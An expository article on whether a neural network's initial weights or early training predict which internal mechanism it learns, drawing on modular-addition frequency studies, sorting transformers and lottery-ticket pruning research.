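# Whether initial weights and early training predict which mechanism a neural network will learn

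## Seeds, initial weights and learned mechanisms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them gradually until the network does its task well. Two training runs that differ only in their random draws often end with equally good scores, but the two networks may reach the same answers by different internal computations, or mechanisms. The question is whether any measurement of the initial weights or early training predicts which mechanism a run will learn, and whether such a predictor would also explain why the network learned it.

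### Weights, training and randomness

A neural network multiplies its input numbers by its weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this over several layers. Before training, the weights contain no information about the task. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), a beginner's text, uses a random number generator to draw each weight independently from a bell curve. These random starting values are called the initial weights, or the initialization.

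Training then repeats one step, often many thousands of times. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The program calculates the slope of the loss with respect to each weight (together, these slopes are the gradient) and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Each step starts with the weights from the previous one, so the order of the examples, called the data order, can affect how the weights change. Most programs shuffle the examples at random.

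The recipe is everything about training except the random draws: the data, the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that uses slopes to update the weights) and the settings. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some step. Researchers can compare a series of checkpoints from one run to see how the network changes internally.

Computers usually compute random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence each time. Changing the seed normally changes both the initial weights and the data order, as *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) explains. That study tried 468 seeds on one unusual type of network and 280 on a conventional type. The conventional networks came out much alike, while some seeds left the unusual ones with very large errors. Finding out whether the initial weights or the data order made the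 difference would require holding one fixed and varying the other.

### Addition on a circle

The standard example of a mechanism comes from modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this picture to explain what some trained networks do. The twelve numbers are placed around a circle, 30 degrees apart, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. Adding 3 to 10 means rotating a further 90 degrees from 300, to 390 degrees. A full turn is 360 degrees, so this is the same position as 30 degrees, which is the position of 1.

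A network has no protractor, but it can store each number as a point with two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle, and combine the points with a school identity:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B.

For 10 and 3, this is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine.

Addition on the clock also works with the numbers in a different order. Suppose each step of 1 turns the circle by 150 degrees instead of 30. Then 10 lands at 1,500 degrees, which is the same as 60, and 3 lands at 450, which is the same as 90. They add up to 150 degrees, the position of 1 on this rearranged clock. The frequency of a circle is the number of turns it makes in a full count from 0 to p, where p is the size of the clock. The ordinary clock has frequency 1 and the rearranged one has frequency 5. In the notation of *Survival of the Fittest Representation*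 (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the circle of frequency k places the number t at the angle 2πkt/p. On a clock of 12, some frequencies don't work on their own because they put different numbers in the same place. With steps of 60 degrees, for example, 1 and 7 coincide. Experimenters mostly avoid this by making p a prime number. A prime clock has (p − 1)/2 different circles, since frequency p − k is the mirror image of frequency k, so there are 56 for p = 113.

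Trained networks commonly use several circles at once because this separates the right answer more clearly from the others. On the small clock, suppose the network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the computed sum. With frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. With frequency 5, the right answer still scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. When the two sets of scores are added, the right answer gets 2 and no other candidate gets more than 1, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit formulas for weights that solve the task this way, and found that ordinary training produces very similar weights.

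The most thorough analysis is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. Their main network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting those five from the network's output reduced its performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. They then trained four more networks from different seeds. All four used the same algorithm, but each relied on its own small set of frequencies. One used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31.

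Whether such networks differ in mechanism depends on how closely they are compared. Zhong and colleagues described two procedures that both begin with numbers on a circle. The "Clock" procedure adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates. The "Pizza" procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc it falls in, because all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a clock of 12, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, though their sums differ, so a network needs additional circles to compensate. Which procedure a network learned depended mainly on its architecture, in particular how much it could use attention, the component that lets one position in the input draw information from the others.

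In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock and Pizza networks run the same algorithm. They reanalysed networks that included two of Zhong and colleagues' own, grouping all the neurons that share a frequency, and found the same flat disc in the Clock network as in the Pizza network. A claim that two seeds gave "different mechanisms" therefore has to specify the level of description. Five networks with different frequencies count as one mechanism for someone who asks how networks add, but someone who wants to edit particular weights has to treat them as five.

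### Judging the mechanism from outside

Dissecting a network takes skilled work, and questions about seeds require dozens or hundreds of networks. Researchers therefore often use out-of-distribution tests instead, which give a network inputs unlike those it trained on. If two networks agree on every familiar input but differ on unfamiliar ones, they cannot be computing the same thing. For example, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained transformers from hundreds of seeds on addition problems of length up to 35 and tested them at length 40. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they report that at many model sizes the runs fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring cluster.

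The substitute is easiest to judge in studies that also examined the networks' internals. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different numbers. They kept the data order fixed and varied only the initial weights. All the networks they compared sorted such lists perfectly. They then switched off the second attention layer in each trained network. Some networks kept sorting just as well, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero, with hardly any in between. The first group are "single-stage" networks, which sort with one attention layer, and the others are "two-stage" networks, which need both.

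Two-stage networks sorted longer lists almost perfectly but single-stage networks did not, so the two types could be told apart without altering the networks. When longer lists are drawn from the same range, the numbers are closer together, and single-stage networks have trouble distinguishing close numbers. They fail even on short lists of consecutive integers. For sorting, performance on longer lists is therefore a good proxy for which mechanism a network has learned.

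The link in sorting between good performance on long inputs and using both layers does not carry over to other tasks. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to find the smallest number in a list, they again got both types, but the single-stage networks did better on long lists. Applying the rule from sorting would therefore have labelled these networks the wrong way round. On a third task, paying out an amount in coins, the networks spread over a range instead of forming two groups.

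Testing only a network's answers can also miss a difference in mechanism. Addition modulo 59 has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. If two networks answer all of them correctly, any difference between them, such as the frequencies they use, can be found only by examining their internals. An out-of-distribution score is evidence about the mechanism, but researchers have to establish how strong that evidence is for each task.

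### Why the seed explains so little

The seed is a cause in the sense that changing it from 41 to 42, with everything else fixed, produces a different network. But the number is an arbitrary label. The random number generator scrambles it so thoroughly that the initial weights from seed 41 are no more similar to those from seed 42 than to those from seed 90,000. Knowing that seed 42 produced a two-stage sorter therefore doesn't help predict what seed 43 will produce.

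Zhao and colleagues point out that the initializations one seed produces in networks of different sizes have "no meaningful relation" to each other. A bigger network needs more random numbers and puts them in different places. Researchers usually fix the seed when they compare models of different sizes, but this does not hold the starting point constant.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), a philosophical study, observes that whether training is sensitive to its initial conditions depends on what counts as a small change in the initial weights and what counts as a significant difference in how they then develop. Changing the seed from 41 to 42 replaces every random weight in the network, so a different outcome is not much evidence that training is sensitive to small changes.

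The initial weights, unlike the seed, are a real property of the network, and they determine the result if the recipe and data order are fixed. Repeating the training run then produces the same network, or very nearly. *TinyCast* (2026) notes that, even with a fixed seed, a rerun can differ in the last digits because of how graphics chips schedule and add up sums. But this determination is trivial, because it holds for every deterministic program and allows us to predict the result only by doing the whole training run and looking at what comes out.

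A short description of a network that predicted its learned mechanism before training finished would be a nontrivial result. Nanda and colleagues' network has more than 200,000 weights. Suppose one could compute from the initial weights just 56 numbers, the initial strength of each frequency, and the strongest few were reliably the ones the trained network used. That would help explain why one run learned frequency 14 and another learned frequency 40, and it would apply to seeds nobody had tried. A predictive measurement from a checkpoint a tenth of the way through training would also be useful, though it would not explain how the network reached that point.

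### What there is to predict

"Which mechanism" covers at least three different things, and a property that predicts one may be useless for another.

The coarsest difference between learned mechanisms is the type of algorithm, such as single-stage or two-stage sorting. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studies another example, in which several circuits inside one transformer could each solve the task and the initial weights determine which one the transformer learns.

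A prediction may also concern which variant of an algorithm a network learns, or where in the network the algorithm is located. In modular addition, for example, the variants use different frequencies. Location matters in transformers because each attention layer contains several parallel units, called attention heads, and any of them could perform a given function. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a 51-million-parameter language model trained from six seeds learned the same retrieval task every time, but with different heads. Switching off the heads that mattered in one model had no effect in the others. Location can also change during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copy what came after it. In three models of about a billion parameters, the ability appeared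 early, but the heads responsible for it kept changing, and some of the strongest early ones had lost the function by the end of training. A prediction of location therefore has to specify the point in training it applies to.

The last target of prediction is when an ability will appear. Many appear abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes how a model that reads A B C A B at first gets no help from the earlier A B, then begins to predict C within a narrow window of training. In modular addition, a network can fit its training examples quickly but get unseen sums right only much later, which is called grokking. In Nanda and colleagues' five runs, the networks had all memorized their training data by about step 1,400 but grokked at different times.

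The recipe alone was enough to predict the type of algorithm, which was the same in all five of those runs, but not the frequencies or the timing, which varied with the seed.

### Three tests for a predictor

A useful predictor has to forecast new runs. With thousands of weights to search, researchers can easily find some quantity that happens to separate the twenty networks they have already trained. They can trust that quantity if they fix it in advance and it also predicts the results for new seeds.

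A predictor also has to beat the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs across seeds. Under Gatmiry and colleagues' baseline settings, 26% of the sorting networks came out two-stage. Always predicting "single-stage" would therefore be right 74% of the time, so a predictor with 75% accuracy is barely better. The problem is worse when predicting which frequencies a network will use. If it uses 5 of 56, predicting that none will be used is correct for 91% of them.

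*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) illustrates both requirements in predicting timing. Thirty small transformers, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, acquired a copying ability between about steps 5,650 and 7,400. A constant guess in the middle of that range would never miss by more than about 13%, which left modest room for improvement. Even so, the time at which a first-layer head that attends to the preceding token appeared correlated at 0.977 with the time at which the copying ability appeared, and the head came a median of 975 steps earlier. The rules for scoring the forecasts were fixed beforehand.

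A correlation like that could still arise if a third factor, such as a generally faster run, caused both the sign and the ability. The remaining test is to change the predictor and see whether the outcome changes. Gatmiry and colleagues did this for sorting. They could push nearly all runs to whichever type they wanted by making the initial weights of one layer slightly larger than those of the other. But the relative scale of the layers is the same for every seed at a given setting, so it cannot predict which runs will be among the 26% that go two-stage when the scales are equal. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether those runs can be identified early in training. A factor can pass the intervention test and fail to predict individual runs, or the reverse. How much of either an explanation needs depends partly on one's theory of causal explanation.

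### Four views

Researchers' results point towards four different answers. The first is that the initial weights already favour one mechanism. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, prove a version of this for a simplified network, where frequencies compete within each neuron and their initial size and alignment determine which one dominates. The second is that early training determines the mechanism, after which different noise no longer changes the result. The third is that the training recipe fixes the probability of each outcome and the seed only selects one at random. The fourth and most pessimistic is that the mechanism depends on the full combination of initial weights and data order, so no summary much shorter than the run itself could predict it. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) lends this last view some support, reporting that a modular-addition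 network came out quite different after noise of about 0.000001 was added to its initial weights.

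## The lottery ticket hypothesis: trainable subnetworks in the initial weights

The best-known argument that the initial weights matter comes from research on pruning, which means deleting weights from a network to reduce the computation it needs. Engineers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. But if they train the remaining small network from new random weights, it usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate, even though it is evidently able to do the task. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that it trains poorly because it lacks the right initial weights.

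The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match it when trained on its own. This subnetwork, called a winning ticket, has to start from the initial weights it had inside the large network and reach at least the same test accuracy in no more training steps. A large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks, like a person holding many lottery tickets, so there is a good chance that at least one has lucky initial weights.

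The initial weights form a list θ₀, and a mask m is a list of the same length with a 1 for each weight to keep and a 0 for each weight to delete. The subnetwork starts from m ⊙ θ₀, which multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. The hypothesis is that if the full network reaches accuracy a after j training steps, some subnetwork whose mask is mostly zeros reaches an accuracy of at least a within j steps.

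Frankle and Carbin also conjectured, but did not test, that ordinary training of the full network works by finding a well-initialized subnetwork and training it. This goes further than the hypothesis, which only claims that the initial weights contain such a subnetwork. The hypothesis could help explain why a network learned one mechanism and not another only if something like the conjecture were true.

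### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found their tickets with a procedure called iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Draw random initial weights and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the remaining weights, typically 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved initial values and return to step 2, keeping the deleted weights at zero.

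Suppose a network has five weights with initial values 0.5, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and training changes them to 0.9, −0.2, 0.02, 0.7 and −0.6. The third weight is now the closest to zero, so the procedure deletes it and resets the others to their initial values of 0.5, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4. The deleted weight was initially larger in magnitude than two of the survivors, so nobody could have identified it from the sizes of the initial weights. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen.

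The first network tested had 266,000 weights and learned to read handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The tickets learned faster as they shrank, down to 21% of the original weights. At that size they reached their lowest loss on held-out examples 38% earlier than the full network. Tickets were most accurate at 13.5% of the weights, where they beat the full network by more than 0.3 percentage points, and they still matched its accuracy at 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best tickets learned up to 3.5 times as fast as the full networks and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

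The procedure was less reliable on two larger image networks, where it found no tickets at the usual step size. It found them in one network when training began with very small steps that gradually grew, but the other also needed a smaller maximum step size. Later researchers working with still larger networks had to reset the weights to their values at an early step of training instead of step zero, which supports the view that early training settles the outcome.

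### The same subnetwork with fresh weights

A ticket consists of a pattern of connections and a set of initial values, and either could explain its success. To separate the two, Frankle and Carbin kept the mask and drew new random values from the original distribution. In the digit network, these reinitialized subnetworks became less accurate than the full network once only about 21% of the weights remained. Tickets with their original values did not become less accurate than the full network until about 3% remained. At 21%, the tickets learned 2.5 times as fast as the reinitialized subnetworks and were half a percentage point more accurate.

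The control doesn't give this result for every network. Another group had found that one of the larger image networks could lose up to 80% of its weights, restart from new random values and still match the original. Frankle and Carbin confirmed this, but found that the initial values mattered after heavier pruning. They suggest that a network with plenty of spare weights can learn from almost any initial values. In *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) repeated the pruning procedure on three types of image classifier until only about 1.2% of the weights remained. They tested both ordinary networks and Bayesian ones, whose weights are probability distributions instead of single numbers, and report that the models relied on the mask and the initial weights to varying degrees.

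Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights, so they do not simply start near their final values. Their exact initial values also mattered little. Adding random noise half as large as the typical initial weight barely changed the tickets' accuracy, and even with noise three times as large as that weight, they did better than the reinitialized subnetworks. Yet reinitializing the subnetworks with values drawn from the tickets' own initial weights hardly helped. The advantage therefore seems to depend on some rough property of each individual weight rather than on the overall spread of values.

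### Signs and masks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, identified this rough property as the sign of each initial weight. They replaced the initial weights of tickets with new random values, with the old values shuffled within each layer, or with values of one fixed size, positive for some weights and negative for others. All three replacements made the tickets train worse. But all three worked better when each new value had the same sign as the one it replaced, and the fixed-size values, which then kept only the signs of the original weights, did as well as the originals.

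Their explanation is that training has difficulty moving a weight across zero. This would also explain why ticket weights move so far. Suppose a weight starts at 0.1 and training takes it to 0.4. A random replacement could just as easily start at −0.1, and would then have to move 0.5 instead of 0.3 and change sign on the way.

Zhou and colleagues also found that networks mostly did better when deleted weights were held at zero than when they were held at their initial values, so the values of these weights matter. Magnitude pruning tends to delete weights that shrank during training, so setting them to zero moves them in the same direction as training did. To test this explanation, the researchers set a deleted weight to zero only if it had shrunk, and otherwise left it at its initial value. The resulting networks did as well as normal tickets after light pruning and better after heavy pruning.

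Applying a mask therefore achieves part of what training does. Zhou and colleagues showed this most directly by applying masks to networks whose weights were still at their random initial values. An untrained network gets about 10% of the MNIST digits right by chance. With an ordinary ticket mask it got nearly 40%, and with a mask that kept only the weights that were large after training and had not changed sign, it got 79%. They then used gradient descent to choose the mask, still without training the weights. With the surviving weights scaled up to compensate for the missing ones, the MNIST network reached 97.8%, compared with 97.7% for normal training. The deepest of their CIFAR-10 networks reached 76.3%, compared with 78.3%.

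*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) extended this to larger networks and reports the first masks that made an untrained network perform as well as a trained dense network (one with all its connections). According to *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026), the 2019 paper found a subnetwork of a random 50-layer network that matched a trained 34-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

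These masks contain a lot of information about the task. A mask for the digit network consists of 266,000 yes-or-no choices, all based on training data. When a ticket does well, some of the success that seems due to its initial weights may therefore be due to the mask.

Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find a Winning Sign*, took the signs of the weights, as well as the mask, from a trained network. Earlier attempts to transfer signs and a mask to new random weights had worked poorly in larger networks. Oh and colleagues traced the problem to resetting the trained parameters of the normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. They therefore mixed these parameters with their initial values, in random proportions, throughout the training of the source network, so that it could work with either the trained or the initial values.

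They then drew new random weights, gave them the signs and mask of the source network, and trained the result. On ImageNet, a 50-layer network with 27% of its weights reached 74.7% accuracy, compared with 75.3% for the dense network. Without the change to the normalization layers, transferring the signs and mask gave 73.2%. On smaller image datasets, the new networks also ended up close to the source network, in that the error rose little along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

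This result supports the importance of signs, but it is evidence against the idea that the initial weights determine which solution the network learns. Oh and colleagues took their signs from the end of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues took theirs from the random initial weights. With trained signs and a trained mask, any random draw of weight magnitudes led to much the same solution.

### Tickets are found in hindsight

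A ticket's mask comes from a trained network, so the ticket might do well simply because training leads it back to the solution that network found. *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win* (Evci, Ioannou and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing tickets with the trained, pruned networks that supplied their masks.

In a digit-recognition network with 95% of its weights deleted, the tickets started at an average distance of 13.6 from the source network's final weights, compared with 17.5 for fresh random weights under the same mask. After training, the tickets were more than three times closer to the source network than networks trained from fresh weights were. The loss did not rise along the straight line between a trained ticket and the source network, but it did for networks trained from fresh weights. Results were similar for a 50-layer ImageNet network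 whose tickets started from the weights at step 2,000 of training.

The trained tickets' predictions also closely matched the source network's, differing on 0.9% of the test digits, compared with 2.8% for networks trained from fresh weights. Predictions from five training runs of the same ticket differed from each other on 0.4% of the digits.

The runs agreed this closely only when the initial weights and the mask came from the same earlier training run. Evci and colleagues also trained networks repeatedly from a single set of fresh random weights under the same mask, and these networks disagreed with each other on 3.2% of the digits. When each network had its own fresh weights, the figure was 3.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Sharing initial weights therefore made the networks hardly more alike, so the initial weights alone do not explain the close agreement.

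Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets succeed by relearning the solution they came from. A ticket's success is therefore not independent evidence that the initial weights favoured that solution, though they may still have influenced it, since the source network started from them too. Researchers also can't use a ticket to predict what a network with a new seed will learn, because they have to train that network first to find its ticket.

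Some of what a ticket contains isn't specific to one network. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *The Elastic Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, turned tickets for one network into tickets for a deeper one by copying whole blocks of layers, with their masks and weights. The resulting tickets were nearly as accurate as those found directly in the deeper network, even though they used none of that network's own random weights.

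### Pruning before training

Forecasting a winning ticket would require choosing the mask before training. Frankle and Carbin tried the simplest rule, deleting the smallest initial weights, and the resulting networks did even worse than reinitialized tickets. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues compared this rule with three more sophisticated ones in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (2020). SNIP uses some training data to estimate how much each weight affects the loss, and deletes the weights with the least effect. GraSP tries to keep the weights that help the gradient pass through the network. SynFlow uses no data and deletes weights on weak paths from input to output.

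All four methods generally did better than random deletion but worse than pruning after training. In one 16-layer image network, SNIP and SynFlow could delete 59% of the weights without reducing the final accuracy. The figure was 20% for random deletion and 93% for magnitude pruning after training.

Frankle and colleagues then shuffled each mask within its layers, so each layer lost as many weights as before, but the weights were now chosen at random. For all four methods, the final accuracy stayed the same or improved. Drawing new initial values made no difference. With GraSP, reversing the ranking and deleting the weights it rated most valuable also made no difference. Shuffling and redrawing did reduce the accuracy of networks pruned after training.

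The only useful information these methods extracted was what proportion of each layer's weights could be removed. These proportions can't explain a difference between two seeds, because they worked just as well with a new random draw of the initial weights. When Frankle and colleagues applied the methods later in training, three of the four became more accurate, and their success depended increasingly on which weights they removed.

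The initial weights may still contain usable information about individual connections, even though four methods failed to find any. The masks that work without training show that the initial weights contain good subnetworks, though finding them requires a search that uses the training data and is itself a kind of training. Frankle and colleagues leave open whether better methods could succeed or whether pruning before training is inherently difficult. The methods were also designed to preserve accuracy, and a property that is a poor predictor of accuracy might still help predict which of two equally accurate mechanisms a network will learn.

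### From trainability to algorithms

Most ticket experiments use image classifiers, whose algorithms are largely unknown. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) looked for tickets in modular addition, where the algorithm is well understood. They trained a small network to add modulo 67 on 40% of the possible pairs. The network memorized these pairs first and generalized to the rest much later, a delay known as grokking. They then used the trained network to make a mask that removed 60% of the weights, and reset the remaining weights to their initial values. When trained, this ticket got the unseen sums right almost as soon as it learned the training examples.

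Masks made earlier in the same run did not work as well. Those made before about epoch 25,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) gave tickets that never fully generalized. All these tickets took their weights from the same initial set, so the difference must have come from what the full network had learned by the time Minegishi and colleagues made each mask.

They also tested two simpler explanations. The ticket has a smaller weight norm, a measure of the overall size of its weights, but shrinking a full network's weights to the same norm did not make it generalize as quickly. Deleting the same share of weights at random, or with the pruning methods SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, did not either. The role of the norm in grokking is still disputed. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar norm, which suggests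 that the norm must reach a threshold. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes the evidence for such a threshold as purely observational and cites Minegishi and colleagues for the point that a low norm is not sufficient. The findings are compatible if the norm has to fall before a network can generalize but something else is needed as well.

After 2,000 steps, the ticket's neurons already had the periodic weights typical of the circle algorithm, while the full network's weights still looked random. The mask, made after the full network had learned this type of algorithm, helped the ticket learn it early.

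In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues took a network that had only memorized its training examples and searched for a mask without changing any weights. Accuracy on unseen sums rose to 92%, so the same weights could memorize or generalize, depending on which of them were active. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* describes proofs that a sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network. A large enough random transformer might therefore contain approximations of both a single-stage and a two-stage sorter. If it does, the presence of a subnetwork for one algorithm can't explain why the network learned that algorithm rather than the other.

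To explain the choice, one would have to show that one candidate starts with an advantage, and the best evidence for this comes from a toy model. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) trained small networks to judge whether a logical formula was true. The formula was true if at least one of its clauses was true, and each clause was true if four particular inputs were all on. A neuron can detect a clause by having positive weights from all of the clause's four inputs. Neurons that count as evidence against the formula have one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore read the mechanism from the signs of the combined weights between the inputs and each neuron.

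They checked every combination of neuron and clause before training. In their full networks with 32 neurons, 39% of these combinations already had a suitable pattern or were one sign away from it. Among the combinations that held a finished pattern after training, 59% had started this close. Starting close was therefore an advantage, but not a requirement. Some combinations that started close also failed to produce a finished pattern, especially on neurons where many patterns were competing for the same weights. A prediction based only on how close each combination started would miss this competition.

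Bebchuk and Shavit also made tickets by deleting half the weights. These tickets relearned 53% of the full network's patterns on the same neurons, compared with 20% under a random mask. Tickets often rebuilt a pattern on a different neuron, so they preserved the type of computation better than its location. Bebchuk and Shavit caution that they have explained tickets only for small networks that compute logical formulas.

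Lottery ticket research has shown that the signs of the initial weights can make a heavily pruned network much easier to train, provided that the mask comes from a trained network, but it has revealed much less about which algorithm the network will learn. In modular addition, one could compare the frequencies used by a full network, by its ticket and by the same subnetwork with fresh initial weights. If only the ticket reused the full network's frequencies, that would be evidence that the initial weights influence which frequencies the network uses. If the reinitialized subnetwork reused them too, the mask alone would be enough to reproduce them. Minegishi and colleagues' measure of periodicity can't distinguish these cases, because it shows how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies but not which ones.

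## Predicting the learned frequencies in modular addition

Before training a network on modular addition, researchers can list the frequencies it might use, whereas finding a winning ticket requires training. They can also use a standard calculation to measure how strongly each frequency is present in the random initial weights. This makes modular addition the best place to look for an initial advantage, and a frequency's initial strength does predict, to some extent, whether the trained network will use it.

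No frequency is inherently better than the others. If a + b = c on a clock with a prime number of positions, then 2a + 2b = 2c, so doubling every number keeps all the sums correct while changing each frequency into a different one. The task is therefore as easy with frequency 7 as with frequency 14, and if one seed leads to 7 and another to 14, the difference must come from the random draws.

### Initial signal and survival

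Ding and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. Each network represents a number as an embedding, a list of 128 weights, and uses two hidden layers of 100 neurons to turn a pair of embeddings into an answer. The embeddings start out random, so they initially contain all 29 frequencies at similar strengths. By the end of training, usually only three to five remain and the rest have faded almost to zero.

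The strength of a frequency is its signal. If Eₙ is the embedding of the number n, the signal of frequency k is |Fₖ|², where

Fₖ = Σ e^(−2πikn/p) · Eₙ, summed over n from 0 to p − 1.

The exponential is an arrow of length 1 whose angle changes by k/p of a full turn from each number to the next. The formula multiplies each arrow by the embedding value of its number and adds up the results. If the values rise and fall k times between 0 and p − 1, the arrows reinforce each other and the sum is large. Otherwise they mostly cancel. For example, suppose the addition is modulo 5 and one coordinate of the embedding has the values 1, 0, −1, 0 and 1 for the numbers 0 to 4. These values fall and rise once, and the signal is 6.85 at frequency 1 but only 0.15 at frequency 2. The full signal is the sum over all 128 coordinates.

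Summing so many random coordinates evens out the differences between frequencies. Ding and colleagues drew their weights from a normal distribution. With these weights, the initial signals average 59 × 128 = 7,552 and typically deviate from that by about 9%. The strongest of the 29 frequencies usually starts about a fifth above the average, so any advantage it has is small at first.

To test whether this advantage matters, Ding and colleagues drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with different random weights in the other layers and different random training data. A frequency's survival rate is the share of the 50 networks that still used it after training. Across the ten embeddings, the correlation between initial signal and survival rate was 0.85, so the initial signal accounts for about 72% of the variation in survival rates.

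That relationship is strong, but it concerns averages over 50 runs. Suppose a frequency with a certain initial signal survives in 20 of its 50 runs. A formula that gives 40% for this signal predicts the survival rate exactly, but it can't be used to identify those 20 runs in advance. Averaging removes the effects of the other layers and the training data, while a forecast for a single run has to account for both. Ding and colleagues originally hoped to predict which frequencies would survive. They turned to survival rates when they found that frequencies with large initial signals survive more often but not always.

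They also measured how closely the initial embeddings of the 59 numbers resemble a circle when projected onto a given frequency. The evidence that a closer resemblance helps the frequency survive was inconclusive.

### Strengthening and weakening a frequency

Ding and colleagues also changed the initial signal directly. They took a random embedding, calculated its frequencies, enlarged or shrank one of them, converted the result back into an embedding and trained the network as usual. The chosen frequency survived in nearly every run when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when they made it much weaker. The initial signal therefore passes the intervention test. This intervention changes which variant of the circle algorithm the network learns, while experiments on sorting have changed the type of algorithm.

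In a second experiment, only two frequencies started with any real strength. The weaker one's signal was some fraction of the stronger one's, and all the rest started at about a millionth. The stronger frequency always survived, and the weaker one survived more often the closer its initial strength was to the stronger one's. But some networks also used frequencies that had started close to zero, even though two much stronger ones were available.

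The reason may be that circles work better in combination. Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from a trained network. One circle couldn't do the task, two still gave a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero. In another test, they removed every frequency from the initial embedding except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run. Other frequencies came back during training, and the network finished with four. Since the removed frequencies all started at exactly zero, their initial signals can't explain which ones came back. That must have depended on something else, such as the initial weights of the other layers or the training data.

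The outcome also depended on which frequencies remained. When Ding and colleagues kept the two strongest survivors of an earlier run, the network learned the task with only those two, and faster than the original network. When they kept two frequencies at random, the network struggled and ended up with at least three. They conclude that the initial embedding strongly influences which frequencies the network learns. But they had identified the two good frequencies by training the network first, as is done to find a winning ticket, so this result doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance. Some pairs of frequencies may also work better together than others.

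There is some evidence for such interactions. Ding and colleagues found that linear equations describe how the signals change during the first 1,000 steps of training. Each signal's rate of change is a weighted sum of all the signals plus a constant. Most of the weights can be set to zero without spoiling the fit. Some of the remaining weights are positive, so that one frequency helps another grow, and some are negative. However, the researchers fitted the weights to completed training runs, so the equations could predict new runs only if the same weights worked for them too.

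### Is 83.8% accuracy good?

Ding and colleagues came closest to forecasting individual frequencies when they trained a classifier to separate the frequencies that would survive from the rest. It used each frequency's initial signal and the change in that signal at the fourth step of training. They included the change because frequencies that shrink less at the very beginning are also more likely to survive. The classifier is a linear support vector machine, which in effect draws the best straight line between two groups of points on a chart. It classified 83.8% of the frequencies correctly.

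Most frequencies die, however, so always predicting death sets a high base rate:

| Survivors out of 29 | Accuracy of always predicting death |
|---|---|
| 3 | 89.7% |
| 4 | 86.2% |
| 5 | 82.8% |

If the data included all the frequencies in their natural proportions, the classifier did about as well as this rule, or perhaps slightly worse. The 83.8% would be impressive if Ding and colleagues had first balanced the data so that half of the examples were survivors, because guessing would then be right only 50% of the time. They do not report whether they did this, or whether they measured the 83.8% on frequencies that were not in the training data.

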